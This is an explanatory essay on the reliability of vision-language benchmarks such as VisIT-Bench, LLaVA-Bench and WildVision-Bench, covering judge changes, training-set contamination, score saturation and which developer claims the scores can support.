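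When a benchmark changes judges, the new judge should mark the old answers too. Suppose model A had a win rate of 62% under the old judge, and model B later gets 66% under the new one. If the new judge gives A's stored answers 67%, B's higher score doesn't show progress. Without those answers, nobody could tell whether the rise came from a better model or from a change in the judge's standards.

### Test items that become public

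A fixed test also loses value if models train on it, and developers rarely disclose what their chatbots have learned from. In 2023, Bitton and colleagues therefore let anyone download the images and instructions but withheld the complete test set. Developers could submit their models' answers for judging, and researchers with a good reason could ask for the test data if they agreed not to train commercial chatbots on it.

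This protection was always partial, because a developer who has the images and instructions can use a strong model to write new answers and train on those. The body of the paper also directs readers to online spreadsheets containing the corpus, which seems to conflict with the appendix about withholding it.

Stanford's measurement database now has an item-level release of Bitton and colleagues' data. It contains 2,391 items, far more than the 592 requests, so an item can't simply be a request. It also has 19 subjects, presumably the systems compared. The release includes models' answers, individual human preferences, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts and the human-checked references. The licence allows companies to use the test set for testing but prohibits commercial training.

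The release is useful for studying the benchmark. Researchers can give the old answers to a new judge, or check whether GPT-4 favoured its own references on the comparisons where all five people disagreed with it. But the release also makes a new model's good score harder to trust, because the model may have trained on the references. This licence doesn't mention non-commercial training, and a licence doesn't stop a web crawler from collecting the references by accident.

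A designer can check for contamination by writing new requests for the same families. Suppose an older model, trained before the benchmark's release, wins 48% of its comparisons on the original requests and 47% on 300 new ones, while a newer model wins 70% on the original requests and 58% on the new ones. The older model's steady score suggests that the new requests are no harder, so the newer model has probably learned from the original ones. The captions and references for both sets need to come from the same procedure, because otherwise the newer model's drop may only reflect a change in how people wrote them.

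Another option is a hidden test set that keeps changing. Lu and colleagues planned one for WildVision and had experts annotate 50 samples as a preview. Replacing requests helps prevent models from being trained on the benchmark but makes old and new scores harder to compare, so some requests should stay in both versions.

### Do the scores still separate models?

VisIT-Bench separated the models of 2023 well. In GPT-4's ranking of 25 September that year, apparently the latest full one, single-image win rates range from 0.2% to 35.1%. That ranking includes no current models, so there is no direct evidence that the benchmark can separate today's leading models.

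LLaVA-Bench has newer results, but mostly for small or old open models:

| Source | What it reports | Results without added methods |
|---|---|---|
| Dastmalchi and colleagues | accuracy marks from GPT-4V, 1 to 10 | LLaVA-1.5 6.79, mPLUG-Owl2 6.48, MiniGPT-4 5.54 |
| Xie and colleagues | accuracy marks from GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 5.45, LLaVA-NeXT 5.40, Qwen2-VL 5.23 |
| *Grounded or Guessing?* | share of the 60 questions answered correctly | 25.0% to 51.7% for five models |

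The marks in the second row are almost equal, but the models differ greatly on MMHal-Bench, a test in the same paper that checks for invented details. Xie and colleagues report a hallucination rate there of 67.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and 29.7% for Qwen2-VL. The LLaVA-Bench marks are probably close because GPT-4o marked each model in a pair with an improved version of the same model. Marks given this way show which version is better, but not how LLaVA compares with Qwen.

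Small gains are also hard to confirm. Dastmalchi and colleagues' method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy score by 0.29. If the spreads they report are standard deviations across answers, the margin of error on that gain is at least 0.5 without a paired analysis.

*Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) marks answers right or wrong, which separates the models more clearly. The best got 31 questions right and the worst 15. But an old problem remains in the answer key. For the question about strawberry yogurt in the fridge, the key gives "No" followed by a list that includes a yogurt of unknown flavour, so "I can't tell" would also be a defensible answer.

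WildVision-Bench may have more room for scores to rise. Stanford AIMS Lab marks it as not saturated, while the lab's *MMBench V1.1 recorded answers* marks MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, as saturated. But the WildVision-Bench label is based on only 22 subjects, compared with 251 for MMBench. GPT-4o already beat the fixed Claude 3 Sonnet answers 80.6% of the time in 2024, so today's leading models could well be close to the top of the scale.

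### Claims and the evidence for them

Each claim below goes further than the score itself. The last column refers to VisIT-Bench and LLaVA-Bench unless it names another source.

| A developer's claim | Evidence it needs | Do these benchmarks supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model gives better answers than model B to requests like these." | Both models' answers to the same requests, a margin of error, a second judge and a human check | Yes, if the developer does all of this and neither model trained on the items |
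| "It beats GPT-4." | A comparison with a named version of GPT-4 that sees the same image | No. They compare it with answers that text-only GPT-4 wrote from descriptions in 2023 |
| "People prefer it." | Votes by the intended users on their own requests, for the version on sale | Only in part. Arena supplies votes from its own visitors, and WildVision-Bench approximates an earlier site's votes |
| "It understands what users mean." | Users' original wording, explicit rewrites and credit for useful questions | No. HAERAE-Vision supplies the first two, mainly in Korean |
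| "It is good at home repair." | A few hundred varied repair requests, with answers that tradespeople have checked | No. VisIT-Bench has about nine items per family |
| "It is safe for medical or accessibility advice." | Expert review of possible harm, enough cases to detect rare mistakes and trials with the people affected | No |
| "It has improved since last year." | Old and new answers to the same requests, marked by one judge, with a check for contamination | Only if somebody kept the old answers and marks them again |
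| "It is a good general assistant." | Evidence on all the uses it is sold for, including long conversations, tools and other media | No. A good score covers single replies about still images |
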